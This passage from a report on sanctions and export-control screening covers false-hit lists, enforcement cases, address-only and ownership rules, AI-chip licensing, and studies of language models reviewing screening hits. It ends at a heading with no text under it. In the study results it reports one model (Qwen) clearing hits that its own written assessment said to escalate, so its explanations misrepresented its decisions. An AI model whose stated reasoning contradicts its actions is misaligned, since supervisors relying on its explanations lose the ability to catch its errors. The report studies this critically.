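A reviewer could clear the Oregon company's order from Tolvar Microelectronics Co., Ltd., of Shenzhen. Suppose the list entry for Tolver Microelectronics gives an address in Xi'an. Both parties are companies, and their names differ by one letter. The different city is only weak evidence that they are separate companies, since Tolver could have moved or opened a branch.

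The reviewer asks for Tolvar's business license and looks up both companies in the official register. The companies have different registration numbers, owners and officers, and their Chinese names use different characters. Tolver is still active in Xi'an, where it makes radar parts. Tolvar makes chargers for electric scooters and was already making them six years before BIS listed Tolver, so it was not set up to replace Tolver after the listing. The reviewer can clear the hit because the records identify both companies and show that they are separate.

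The Ohio company's hit is harder to resolve. Its customer is Kestrel Bay Trading LLC. Suppose the Entity List gives the address of Kestral Bay General Trading as Office 305, Marsa Tower, Al Khor Street, Deira, Dubai. The order gives the customer's address as Marsa Building, Al-Khor Road, Deira, with no office number. The customer sends a trade license that is dated four months after the listing and names a manager but no owners. It writes that it has never heard of the listed company, but it doesn't reply when asked who its own owners are. The reviewer can find no registration record for the listed company.

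The Ohio company should treat the address as a match, even though none of this proves that the two are the same company. Under BIS's answer, the differences in the road and building names are probably immaterial, and without the missing office number the reviewer cannot confidently conclude that the addresses differ. If the entry's license requirement covers the sensors, the company can apply for a license, ask BIS for guidance or decline the order. Ownership papers from the customer could still change this conclusion.

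### Who decides, and what they record

Many organizations divide review into two levels. First-level reviewers clear the obvious false matches and escalate the rest to people with more training or authority. At the University of North Carolina, staff in each department do the first review and the Export Compliance Office does the second. Department staff may clear a company hit that the screening program marks as alert level 1, but must escalate one at level 2 or higher. They also escalate any hit they think is real or can't decide on. Researchers have also tested language models for first-level review.

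Second-level reviewers usually see only the hits that first-level reviewers send them. If a first-level reviewer wrongly clears a listed party, nobody more senior will notice unless the office also checks a sample of cleared hits.

A senior reviewer who is still unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. In 2015 OFAC told companies that found several similarities to call its hotline, but since September 2026 it has said in its guidance that it does not confirm true or false matches and that companies should decide for themselves according to risk.

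Once the reviewer confirms a match on a BIS list, the exporter follows the rules for that list. For a match on an OFAC list, it checks whether a license or exemption covers the sale. If none does and the customer is on the Specially Designated Nationals list, refusing the order may not be enough. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the example of a bank that receives an account application and initial deposit from someone on that list and must freeze the deposit and decline to open the account. By the same logic, an exporter that had taken a deposit on an order would have to freeze the money instead of returning it. It would have to report this to OFAC within 10 business days and, if it still held the money on June 30, file an annual report by September 30.

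Exporters should keep a record of the hits they clear. OFAC advises companies to document how they investigated a possible match and what information they relied on, and it may ask to see these records. A useful record includes a copy of the list entry as it stood on the day of the review, because the agency may later amend it. A note that gives only the result, such as "not a match", would not help anyone check the decision.

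OFAC and BIS have different retention periods for records. OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) confirmed an extension of certain record-keeping requirements from five years to ten, to match the period in which the government can bring a case over certain sanctions violations. Under BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention*, exporters must keep the required records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. If an exporter shipped an item in 2026 and knew that its distributor had re-exported it in 2028, the five years would run until at least 2033. An exporter that checks both agencies' lists in one search may find it simplest to keep records of every review for ten years.

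### False-hit lists

A company that has cleared a customer does not want to review the same hit on every order. Many companies therefore keep a *false-hit list*, a record of cleared parties that stops the same hit from coming up again. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance*, issued in October 2015, accepts this as a common and legitimate practice but urges companies to review the entries. It suggests four measures:

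- Compliance staff help write the rules for the list, oversee its use and review it periodically.
- If OFAC adds or changes an entry that resembles a cleared party, the software does not automatically suppress the new hit.
- The company amends the list when a sanctions program changes, for example when OFAC revokes a general license (a standing permission for a type of transaction).
- A meaningful change in a customer's ownership, business, address or other details triggers a new review.

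How the software stores a clearance affects the second measure. Suppose the Oregon company clears Tolvar in March, and in July BIS lists another company named Tolvar Microelectronics. If the false-hit list suppresses every hit on the customer's name, nobody will see the new one. If it suppresses only the pairing of this customer with the Tolver entry, the July listing will produce a hit.

A clearance can also become wrong because the rules change, even if the customer and its name stay the same. In May 2009 M&I Bank put a carpet company on its false-hit list because the word "Persian" in the company's name kept producing alerts. At the time, a general license allowed imports of Iranian carpets, but OFAC revoked it in September 2010. The bank left the company on the list, and in early 2011 it processed six transfers worth $67,357 to pay for Iranian carpets. According to OFAC's *Enforcement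 Information for October 21, 2015*, another bank stopped the first transfer and asked about it. An M&I employee learned that the money was for Iranian goods but did not escalate the matter, and the bank processed five more transfers. OFAC issued a finding of violation, with no fine, to M&I's successor, BMO Harris.

The New York branch of Banco do Brasil originally cleared a Brazilian importer on unsound grounds. The branch's software kept flagging the company, which was called Isfahan, after the Iranian city. In June 2010 the branch added it to its "Good Guy Exception List", relying on the company's verbal assurance that it did not trade with Iran. Over the following months, the software automatically cleared three transfers that partly paid for Iranian goods.

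In October 2011 another US bank asked for the documents behind a fourth transfer. The New York branch had a poor copy of the invoice, decided that it did not mention Iran, and passed it on. The other bank found references to Iran on the same copy and rejected the payment. The branch then processed three more transfers for the importer. Its software stopped two of them because the customer's address no longer matched the one on the exception list, the kind of check OFAC recommends. But reviewers released both without asking for more information, in one case relying on the earlier reading of the invoice. The branch settled for $139,500, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 4, 2015*.

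Both cases involved banks, and the words at issue were linked to a country rather than being the names of listed parties. But an exporter's false-hit list works the same way, and either mistake could let a listed customer through.

### PayPal's seven alerts

A company can repeat an old mistake even without a formal false-hit list. On January 12, 2009, the US State Department designated Kursad Zafer Cire, a PayPal customer, under an order aimed at people who spread weapons of mass destruction or support those who do. PayPal's screening filter failed to identify him for about six months because, PayPal later said, it was not "working properly". According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for March 25, 2015*, the filter then flagged his account five times, on July 30, September 3, October 21, October 24 and November 16. Each time, a different employee dismissed the alert without asking Cire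 for any information.

OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with PayPal explains why five employees dismissed alerts about Cire. The first mistakenly thought the alert was meant to confirm his name and address. The next four dismissed their alerts because colleagues had dismissed the earlier ones, which PayPal said made the new alerts look like duplicates. PayPal acknowledged that dismissing the alerts this way broke its own procedures.

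The filter flagged Cire again in February 2013. This time the employee followed the procedure by opening a case, restricting the account and asking for documents. Cire sent a copy of his passport, and his date and place of birth were the same as the listed man's. The employee dismissed the alert anyway, apparently because of a misunderstanding about why the filter had raised it. PayPal blocked the account on April 3, 2013, after the seventh alert.

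Between October 20, 2009 and April 1, 2013, PayPal processed 136 transactions for Cire, worth $7,091.77. The first two alerts came before any of these, so the right decision on either would have prevented them all. OFAC found that PayPal had shown "reckless disregard" for US sanctions. PayPal paid $7,658,300 to settle these and 350 other apparent violations, but the Cire transactions accounted for $17 million of the $17,018,443 base penalty that OFAC started from.

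The mistakes need different remedies. If PayPal's staff could have seen why their colleagues had dismissed the earlier alerts, they might have noticed that nobody had compared Cire with the list entry. In 2013 the employee had all the necessary evidence but did not understand what to compare it with. Showing the list entry beside the customer's documents would have made that mistake much harder.

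### Do false matches make reviewers careless?

Screening vendors often claim that large numbers of false matches wear reviewers down. MemberCheck's *Sanctions Screening Best Practice What Financial Institutions Get Wrong*, for example, warns that thousands of false positives a day degrade analysts' performance and make them more likely to miss a true match. This is plausible, but it is an assertion from a company that sells screening products. The FCA's similar warning about busy teams is more credible because the regulator had examined firms' systems, although it did not publish its test scores.

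The PayPal case is good evidence that reviewers may copy an earlier decision without checking it, which could happen even in an office with three hits a week. Banco do Brasil's reviewers did much the same. OFAC's account of the PayPal case does not mention how many alerts the employees handled or whether they were tired, so it does not prove that fatigue from too many alerts causes such mistakes.

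Careless review would be hard to detect where true matches are rare. A reviewer who cleared all 240 of the laboratory exporter's hits without reading them would be right about 97 percent of the time, and the eight mistakes would probably go unnoticed. This does not show that a long queue causes careless review.

An exporter could test its reviewers by planting listed parties disguised as ordinary customers in the queue, assigning them at random to busy and quiet weeks. If reviewers wrongly cleared 2 of 40 in the quiet weeks and 12 of 40 in the busy ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The exporter could also attach a fake record of an earlier clearance to half of the planted hits, to see whether its reviewers make the same mistake as PayPal's.

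## Addresses and ownership that name matching does not cover

Planted hits can show whether reviewers recognize a listed party once the software has found one, but not how many customers are buying for a listed party under an unlisted name. At a threshold of 85, the laboratory exporter's software caught 8 of its 10 listed customers, a recall of 80 percent. Suppose another 15 customers are unlisted companies that listed parties own or use as buyers, with names that resemble nothing on the lists. The software would catch none of them, yet its recall would still be 80 percent and reviewers would still have 232 false matches to clear. The exporter would have found only 8 of the 25 customers it needed to find.

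A lower match threshold wouldn't catch these names, because they are not misspellings of listed ones. The exporter has to compare other facts, mainly the customer's address and ownership.

### Addresses without names

In June 2024 BIS began adding entries to the Entity List that consist only of an address. The first eight were in Hong Kong, and BIS associated them with the transshipment of sensitive goods to Russia. BIS was concerned about shell companies that used service providers at those addresses. If BIS lists one shell company by name, its owners can order through another, but the new company may well use the same office.

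An address-only entry applies to every company that uses the address, whatever its name and whichever of the four roles it has in the sale. In this report's terms, the address is the listed party, so even a blameless tenant is a true match. The exporter doesn't have to work out who the tenant is, but it needs a license for the items the entry covers. BIS's August 2024 answers on address screening give the example of an entry that covers only items on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalog of controlled goods, and on one supplementary list. Under such an entry, an exporter could still sell a tenant an ordinary desk lamp without a license. If a company at the address is also on the Entity List by name, the stricter of the two entries applies.

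BIS strongly recommends screening addresses as well as names. Users can screen an address in the free Consolidated Screening List search by leaving the name blank, turning off the fuzzy name mode and entering the address.

Commercial programs may need more adjustment because many were built around names. For example, if a program averages the name and address scores and counts a missing name as zero, even a perfect address match will score only 50.

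Edit distance also works badly on addresses. The Kestral company in Dubai has its listed address at Office 305, Marsa Tower, Al Khor Street, Deira. With the city and without punctuation, that address has 49 characters. The address of Office 306, a different office, differs in only one of them, so the similarity is 0.98. Two of the sample addresses that BIS would treat as the same have a similarity of only 0.72, so no threshold on this score can accept that pair and reject the two Dubai offices.

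A better program would compare the room number, building and street separately. It could then distinguish 305 from 306 and treat "Suite 3" and "Room 03" as probably the same room.

### Sharing an address with a listed company

More often an address appears on the list as part of a named company's entry. Exporting to an unlisted customer at that address does not automatically require a license, but BIS treats the shared address, which it calls co-location, as a red flag. The exporter must do enough research to verify that the customer is not the listed company and does not intend to pass the goods on to it.

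Registration papers may show that the customer is not the listed company, but no certificate can prove what the customer will do with the item later. The reviewer has to ask whether the customer has a business that would use the item, whether the quantity makes sense, and whether the two companies share owners or managers. A hit can therefore be a good reason to stop the sale even if it is a false match and the customer is a different company.

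Shared offices make co-location hits common. Suppose a corporate-services firm in Hong Kong lets 300 small companies use its office as their registered address, and BIS lists one of them by name. An exporter that sells to four of the others will get four co-location hits. The usual remedies for false matches, such as cleaning the text or giving common words less weight, can't separate the companies because their addresses are identical.

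A shared address is strong evidence of a connection if only two companies use the office, but if 300 use it, most of them probably have nothing to do with each other. Even then, the address is worth checking, because someone who sets up a replacement for a listed company may go back to the same service provider.

When BIS lists an address, exporters no longer have to make this inquiry, but the burden shifts to the tenants, who may lose suppliers because of a neighbor's conduct. BIS's 2025 ownership rule does not extend to the subsidiaries of an unlisted company that is located at a listed address, because a subsidiary located elsewhere may not pose the same risk.

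### Teledyne FLIR's eight shipments

A February 2026 settlement involving Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, shows how a company can miss an address-only entry it knows about. One of the eight Hong Kong addresses, which BIS calls Address 04, is Room 803 of Chevalier House, on Chatham Road South in Tsim Sha Tsui. Its entry took effect on June 12, 2024. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC* (2026), soon after BIS published the rule, Teledyne asked its screening vendor to confirm that the software would screen for the new entries. The vendor replied that it knew about them and was addressing the matter internally. Around August, it alerted its customers to the addresses.

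Meanwhile the company kept shipping, sending thermal cameras to Address 04 on June 19 and 26, August 23, September 24 and 26, October 25, November 27 and December 12. In February 2025 an employee saw a notification about a transaction involving the address, realized that the license requirement dated from the previous June, and reported it to the compliance department. Teledyne then disclosed the shipments to BIS.

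The company agreed to pay $1,000,000 to settle 19 charges, only eight of which concerned Address 04. Nine others concerned cameras exported from Sweden to China after the company undervalued their US parts, one concerned a pricing arrangement designed partly to avoid the license rules, and one concerned missing records. The order does not divide the penalty among the charges. At the maximum of $374,474 per violation that BIS quoted, the eight Address 04 shipments alone could have brought a penalty of about $3 million, or more if twice the value of the shipments was higher.

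The violation was sending controlled items to the address without a license. BIS did not name the customer or allege that the cameras went on to Russia. The order also does not explain how the software failed. It describes the February notification as the first that an employee identified, so the software may have produced no earlier ones, or nobody may have noticed them.

Asking the vendor did not protect Teledyne. The company asked a good question promptly, but the vendor replied only that work was in progress. Because there were only eight new addresses, someone could have searched the customer file for them by hand until the vendor could show that a test order for Room 803 produced a hit. The law firm Crowell & Moring similarly advised exporters to make sure that their providers screen for address-only entries and that the matching logic catches them. It added that such entries often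 need manual review.

### Companies that listed parties own

A subsidiary can have a different name, address and country from its listed parent. Under OFAC's *50 percent rule*, a company's property is generally blocked if parties whose property OFAC has blocked own at least half of the company, directly or indirectly, alone or together, even if OFAC has not named it. Sanctions covered Cobham's Russian buyer through this rule.

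BIS long took a narrower view, under which an Entity List entry covered a listed company's branches in the same country, but not a subsidiary with its own legal identity unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, acknowledged that listed companies could get around the restrictions by creating new foreign companies, which BIS then had to find and list one at a time. The rule adopted OFAC's 50 percent threshold and took effect at the end of September 2025.

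| | OFAC's 50 percent rule | BIS's Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Owners that count | Parties whose property OFAC has blocked | Parties on the Entity List or Military End-User List, and those on the Specially Designated Nationals list under certain programs |
| Effect on the owned company | US persons generally may not deal with it and must freeze its property | Exporters need a license on the same terms as for its listed owner |
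| Who must comply | Mainly US persons | Anyone, in any country, who exports or re-exports items that the US export rules cover |

To calculate ownership, the exporter starts with the listed parties and works down through the companies they hold stakes in. For each company, the exporter adds up the stakes that restricted parties hold directly. If the total is 50 percent or more, the company is also restricted, and any stake it holds in another company counts in full toward that company's total.

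In one BIS example, Companies A and B are both on the Entity List. A owns 35 percent of Company C, and B owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the rule covers C. C owns 50 percent of Company D, so the rule covers D too, even though A and B together indirectly own only 25 percent of it (0.50 × 0.50). If B owned 14 percent of C, the rule would cover neither C nor D.

The owners may face different restrictions. In the example, an exporter needs a license to send A any item that the export rules cover, and BIS presumes that it will deny the application. For B, the exporter needs one only for items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS decides case by case. A's stricter terms apply to C and D, and would apply even if A held the 15 percent and B the 35.

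OFAC's method of counting ownership can also leave out a company that a listed party mostly owns. The law firm Davis Polk gives an example in which a listed company owns 40 percent of a customer directly and 49 percent of a holding company that owns the other 60 percent. The listed company's total interest in the customer is 0.40 + 0.49 × 0.60, or about 69 percent. But because its stake in the holding company is just under the 50 percent threshold, OFAC disregards the holding company's share, counts only the direct 40 percent, and does not consider the customer blocked. Davis Polk expected BIS to take a similar approach.

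So a listed party could arrange its holdings to stay below half, and the rule does not cover a company that a listed party controls without owning half of it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that BIS confirmed that control alone does not trigger the rule, but warned about red flags. Under the rule, a significant minority stake or a shared board member is a reason to investigate. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, it has to resolve the question, obtain a license or find an exception that applies.

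### What ownership screening would take

BIS stated that exporters could be liable under the Affiliates Rule without fault and had an affirmative duty to determine who owns the other parties to a sale. It also conceded that the Consolidated Screening List would no longer include everyone that the Entity List restrictions cover, so even a perfect search of the list would not identify every restricted party.

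Exporters would have to get ownership data from private vendors. SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025) reported that these vendors use different data sets and can reach different conclusions about the same company. The association also doubted that existing tools could identify companies like C, in which no single listed owner holds half but several together do. SIA represents US chip makers and wanted BIS to delay and narrow the rule, so it had reason to stress the difficulties. But the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) also observed that no tool has complete ownership data, and asked whether BIS would penalize an exporter whose tool had missed an owner.

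Estimates of the rule's reach vary with what they count. SIA thought it would add thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of companies to those already restricted. BIS expected the main Entity List changes to produce only about 170 more license applications a year. Both could be right if few of these companies buy US goods, or if exporters stop selling to them instead of applying for licenses.

BIS argued that the added burden would be modest because companies should already be checking ownership for OFAC's purposes. That argument is reasonable for US exporters but weaker for foreign companies that resell American goods without any US person involved, since OFAC's rule often doesn't reach them. SIA warned that many of these companies might avoid US parts rather than keep checking their customers' owners. It would have preferred BIS to apply the rule only where there was evidence that a listed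 company had diverted goods to its affiliates.

Ownership checks would also add false matches on names. At a threshold of 85, the laboratory exporter gets 12 hits for every 1,000 parties. If it also screened three owners for each of its 20,000 parties, it would check 60,000 more names and, at the same rate, get 720 more hits. The true number could well be higher, because many owners are individuals, who share names more often than companies do.

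The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and in November 2026 extended the suspension by two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to trade relations with China. In its notice, BIS gave no reason but said it would consider public comments on the rule in future rulemaking. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return on January 10, 2027. Meanwhile, OFAC's rule still applies, and exporters may not ignore signs that a customer is buying for a listed company.

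### Headquarters and ultimate parents

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a BIS license to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this applies even if the company itself is located elsewhere. An exporter therefore needs a license to send these chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen software company, even if neither company is on any restricted-party list.

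The rule did not stop the same software company from renting computing power in someone else's data center. BIS had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to the export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires exporters to get a license if they know the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. The new rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those online stores use.

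"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines the speed and precision of chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 Nvidia H100 chips reach that threshold. Data centers that operate as a linked whole count together toward it.

The same rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting.

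An exporter may therefore have to trace two sets of owners for one order. Suppose a data center in Malaysia orders 1,000 H100 chips. Its ultimate parent is in Texas, so the license requirement for Malaysia does not apply. But the exporter learns that the data center will rent all the chips to a startup in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Beijing. The sale now needs a license under the data-center provision, yet a name search could find no match for either company or its parent.

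BIS requires chip exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. This test is broader than the Affiliates Rule, which counts only ownership. The license requirement depends on what the exporter knew, but the regulations define knowledge broadly enough that an exporter can't avoid it by declining to ask.

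A license can also become necessary after the sale. If the data center had no such client when it bought the chips but takes one on two years later, its owner or operator will need a license then. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a license.

### A real estate company that ordered AI chips

In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals living in the United States with conspiring to export advanced AI chips to China. According to the indictment, as summarized in Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, they ordered the chips through a Florida front company called Janford Realtor, LLC, and their paperwork named end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors allege that the scheme ran from September 2023 to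 November 2025 and brought in nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China.

A name check could have helped if the buyer, or anyone named in its paperwork, had been a listed party. Morrison Foerster's account does not mention any listed party among them. If there was none, a search for "Janford Realtor" would have returned nothing or a few false matches with similar names, which a reviewer would have been right to clear. The ownership rules would not have applied without a listed owner, and a check of the company's headquarters would have shown a Florida location.

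The name was still informative, because a company that calls itself a realtor has no obvious use for advanced AI chips, just as the small bakery in BIS's example has none for sophisticated lasers. A seller who asked what the chips were for, and whether the supposed users in Malaysia and Thailand had a data center to put them in, would have had a better chance of uncovering the scheme than one who adjusted a name-matching threshold. A bank that handled the payments could have asked why a Florida realtor was receiving millions of dollars from China.

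## Language models as reviewers of hits

Matching software lacks the general knowledge that leads a reviewer to ask why a realtor needs AI chips. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have a lot of this knowledge, so researchers have tested them as reviewers of hits. In most tests, the models left people far fewer false matches to read than simpler methods did, but they also cleared some listed parties. Two of the five studies used invented customers or invented name variants. In the one study that used a company's real hits, a leading model missed almost 30 percent of the true matches.

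### Comparing pairs of names

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve Board study by Allen and Hatfield (2025), compared language models with string matching on 2,756 pairs of names or addresses. It paired each of 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with an identical copy, a variant that should match, a lookalike that should not, and an unrelated name or address. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the variants and lookalikes. For "Havin Bank Limited", the variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the lookalike was "Haven Banking Co."

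Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four developers, scored every pair from 0 to 100. The best string method took the highest of several string scores after the researchers standardized common abbreviations. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false matches than this method and found 11 percent more true matches. The smaller models produced 80 percent fewer false matches and found the same number of true ones. Compared with ordinary string methods on uncleaned text, the models found 40 percent more true matches, so simple cleaning could account for much of that advantage.

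Most of the models' scores were below 10 or above 90, so moving the threshold changed little. An exporter could set a high threshold without losing many true matches. But if a model gave a listed party a score of 5, no reasonable threshold would flag that party.

The data were easier than an exporter's in two ways. Half of the pairs were true matches, compared with 1 in 30 of the laboratory exporter's hits. If the 92 percent reduction held for the exporter, its 232 false matches would fall to about 19, still more than its 8 true ones. The names and addresses also came from only ten countries, all in western Europe, North America, Australia or New Zealand. Allen and Hatfield chose countries whose data they could check themselves, and left out personal names because so many are transliterated.

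The study's definition of a correct answer is a bigger problem for exporters. A model earned credit for deciding that "Haven Banking Co." was not "Havin Bank Limited", but a typing error or a deliberate change could produce the same difference. BIS treats such a near match as a red flag. A model that did well on the test might dismiss the match between Kestrel Bay Trading and Kestral Bay General Trading because the names differ, but the Ohio company has to find out whether they are the same firm.

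### Model cascades

The larger models took about 180 seconds on average to compare 400 pairs, while the string methods took about 0.007 seconds. This difference matters greatly when searching a list but very little when reviewing hits. The laboratory exporter has 20,000 parties to compare with about 57,000 listed names, or 1.14 billion pairs. Comparing one pair at a time at the measured speeds, string matching would take about five and a half hours and a language model about 16 years. The model could review the exporter's 240 hits in under two minutes.

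To save time, Allen and Hatfield proposed a *cascade*, which uses cheap methods for the easy pairs and a language model for the rest:

1. If the two strings are identical, the cascade returns a score of 100.
2. Otherwise it calculates the combined string score. If this is below 45, the cascade returns 0.
3. If the string score is above 98, it returns 100.
4. Any other pair goes to the language model, which supplies the final score.

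Tolvar Microelectronics and Tolver Microelectronics would get a string score of about 96, so the pair would go to the model for a decision. The cascade cut the larger models' average time by 45 percent, to 99 seconds, with almost no change in accuracy. The fastest of these models took 49 seconds. The cascade could save much more time in a full search, where nearly all the pairs are unrelated and would stop at the second step.

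Allen and Hatfield chose the two bounds based on how string scores related to results in their own data, so another customer file may need different ones. The lower bound is the riskier of the two because it can discard a true match before the model reviews it. For example, UESTC, the acronym that Mohawk screened, would score well below 45 against the university's full name, so the cascade would discard the match even though a language model would probably recognize the acronym.

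A score of 100 in the cascade means only that the names match, so someone would still have to compare addresses and registration numbers.

### Following a written policy

Huyut gave language models a task closer to a reviewer's job. The study used 12,200 invented bank customers, of whom 1,200 represented listed people. The search described earlier returned 7,383 hits, of which 5,823 came from string matching alone. Three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, reviewed each hit using the customer's record, the full list entry and a 291-word policy.

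The policy allowed a model to clear a hit only if the birth date conflicted with every listed date or the name was clearly a different one. Small slips, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts, and spelling variants did not count as different names. Huyut compared the models against three fixed rules. The table covers the hits from string matching, and its last column leaves out listed people whom the search had already missed.

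| Reviewer | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened | Listed people cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: escalate everything | 135.5 | 0% |
| Rule: escalate only exact birth dates | 24.4 | 49.1% |
| Rule: clear only conflicting birth dates | 24.4 | 1.8% (0% after a correction) |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% |

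The exact-date rule missed about half of the listed people because half of their birth dates contained a small error. The third rule allowed for these errors, which makes it the fairest comparison for the models. It escalated 298 innocent customers, while Gemma escalated seven.

That saving is probably larger than a real bank would see. Most of it came from invented customers who had a listed person's exact birth date and a similar but different surname, so only a judgment about the name could clear them. By the earlier estimate, an innocent person has about a 1 in 14,600 chance of sharing a particular birth date, so in a bank with reliable dates, the fixed rule would already clear nearly all false matches. A similar surname with an identical birth date would also be a good reason to escalate, yet Gemma scored well in the test by clearing almost all such customers.

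### The error that reversed the safety result

Huyut registered a safety test before running the models. The test required evidence that a model's miss rate was no more than two percentage points above that of the rule that cleared hits only when dates conflicted. All three models passed.

Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed some listed people, which should have been impossible because none of them was supposed to have a conflicting date. The error came from the program that created the customers. It simulated a small mistake in a birth date by changing one digit of the day, but if the result was zero or above 28, it used the 18th instead. A listed person born on May 30 could therefore become a customer born on May 18, which counts as a conflict under the policy.

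The program had made this error for 21 customers, and the search had returned 20 of them. The rule correctly cleared all 20 under the policy, but the study counted them as misses. The models broke the policy by escalating 19 or 20 of them, and the study counted those decisions as correct.

Without these customers, the rule missed none of the remaining 1,097 listed people. DeepSeek missed 21, Qwen 24 and Gemma 17. The upper ends of the confidence intervals were 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points above the rule's miss rate, so no model passed. The data can't rule out a true gap of more than two points, but they don't prove one either. The study also had no human reviewers for comparison, and people make such mistakes too, as when PayPal's employees cleared the same listed customer six times.

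The models made different kinds of mistakes. Of DeepSeek's 21 misses, 20 involved a small date slip, which it usually classified as a conflict although the policy said otherwise. In 11 of Gemma's 17 misses, it classified a variant of the listed name as a different name. In 17 of Qwen's 24 misses, it cleared the hit even though its written assessment called for escalation. A supervisor who checked only Qwen's explanations would have missed these errors.

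### Real records and other scripts

In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of matching real records of people, companies and other entities. They used samples of up to about 10,000 pairs from a set of 755,540 that OpenSanctions analysts had labelled as describing the same entity or different ones. GPT-4o was right 98.4 percent of the time, against 85.5 percent for OpenSanctions' older rule-based program. The older program missed slightly fewer true matches (0.6 percent, against 0.9 percent for GPT-4o), but it wrongly matched about 62 percent of the pairs that were different entities, compared with about 4 percent for GPT-4o.

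A newer model was not necessarily safer. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out well after GPT-4o, missed about 8 percent of the true matches.

Companies and other organizations make up 23 percent of the pairs, with almost equal numbers of matches and non-matches. This makes the test more relevant to exporters than one of personal names, but Smith and colleagues did not report accuracy for companies separately. True matches make up 77 percent of all the pairs, so a program that called every pair a match would be right 77 percent of the time. A third of the pairs are records, such as political appointments, that OpenSanctions merged automatically without an analyst comparing them.

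The models mostly erred in two ways. They missed matches between names in different scripts, and they treated small discrepancies in dates or identification numbers as proof that the entities were different, as DeepSeek did in Huyut's study.

*Same Entity, Different Script* examined the first problem by asking models whether two names belonged to the same person. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, correctly identified 35 percent of the matching pairs when the names were in Latin letters, but only 8.5 percent when the same people's names were in Devanagari. The pairs were hard, since many linked a person's usual name with a pseudonym or birth name. Even so, the model usually gave matching pairs higher scores than non-matching ones. Moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" raised its average accuracy on the two kinds of pair from about 53 to 88 percent. An exporter that can see a model's scores could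 therefore use known matches to set a separate cutoff for each script.

The least encouraging results come from real customers. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 11,846 hits from TikTok Pay, a payment service. Only 156 were true matches, so a program that cleared everything would have been 98.7 percent accurate. GPT-4o, with no special preparation, caught 70.5 percent of the true matches and cleared 65.4 percent of the false ones. It would have let 46 people on the watchlist through and left about 4,000 false matches for human review.

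The same model had missed fewer than 1 percent of the true matches in OpenSanctions Pairs. The two tests used different records and instructions, so the reason for the gap is uncertain, but one likely cause is that GPT-4o did not know the compliance team's own rules. He and colleagues built a system that could ask the team questions and store the answers. After 1,000 questions, the share of true matches it caught had risen to 89 percent and the share of false ones it cleared to 80 percent. After 3,121 questions, the figures were 94 and 88 percent, though the system still missed 9 of the 156 true matches. It took less than half a minute per hit, compared with about 12 minutes for an expert.

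### What vendors claim

Vendors' figures for AI review are claims about their own products. Descartes sells AI Assist, an add-on for Visual Compliance, the screening program that the University of North Carolina uses. Descartes claims that AI Assist reduces false matches by up to 60 percent, and cites a customer whose daily hits fell from more than 50,000 to between 20,000 and 25,000. Another Descartes page claims reductions of 20 to 60 percent. A Descartes manager told Supply & Demand Chain Executive that false positives had fallen to "fractions of a percent" for some customers, but did not say what the percentage was of.

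None of these claims includes a miss rate. A program that hid 60 percent of hits at random would also reduce false matches by about 60 percent, but it would hide about 60 percent of the listed parties. Descartes says users can set how much the tool filters and can still see every hit it sets aside, so a buyer could check some of them.

The Descartes figures also can't be compared directly with the studies of language models. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Descartes Launches AI Tool for Trade Compliance* (2025) describes the product as using machine learning algorithms, which don't necessarily include a language model. Oracle does use generative AI, but for a different task. According to Oracle's *Enhanced Name Matching for Sanctions Screening*, its software now extracts a full name from the text and searches for it as a whole instead of word by word. Oracle claims this significantly reduces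 incorrect matches, but gives no figure there.

### Listed parties that the search never returns

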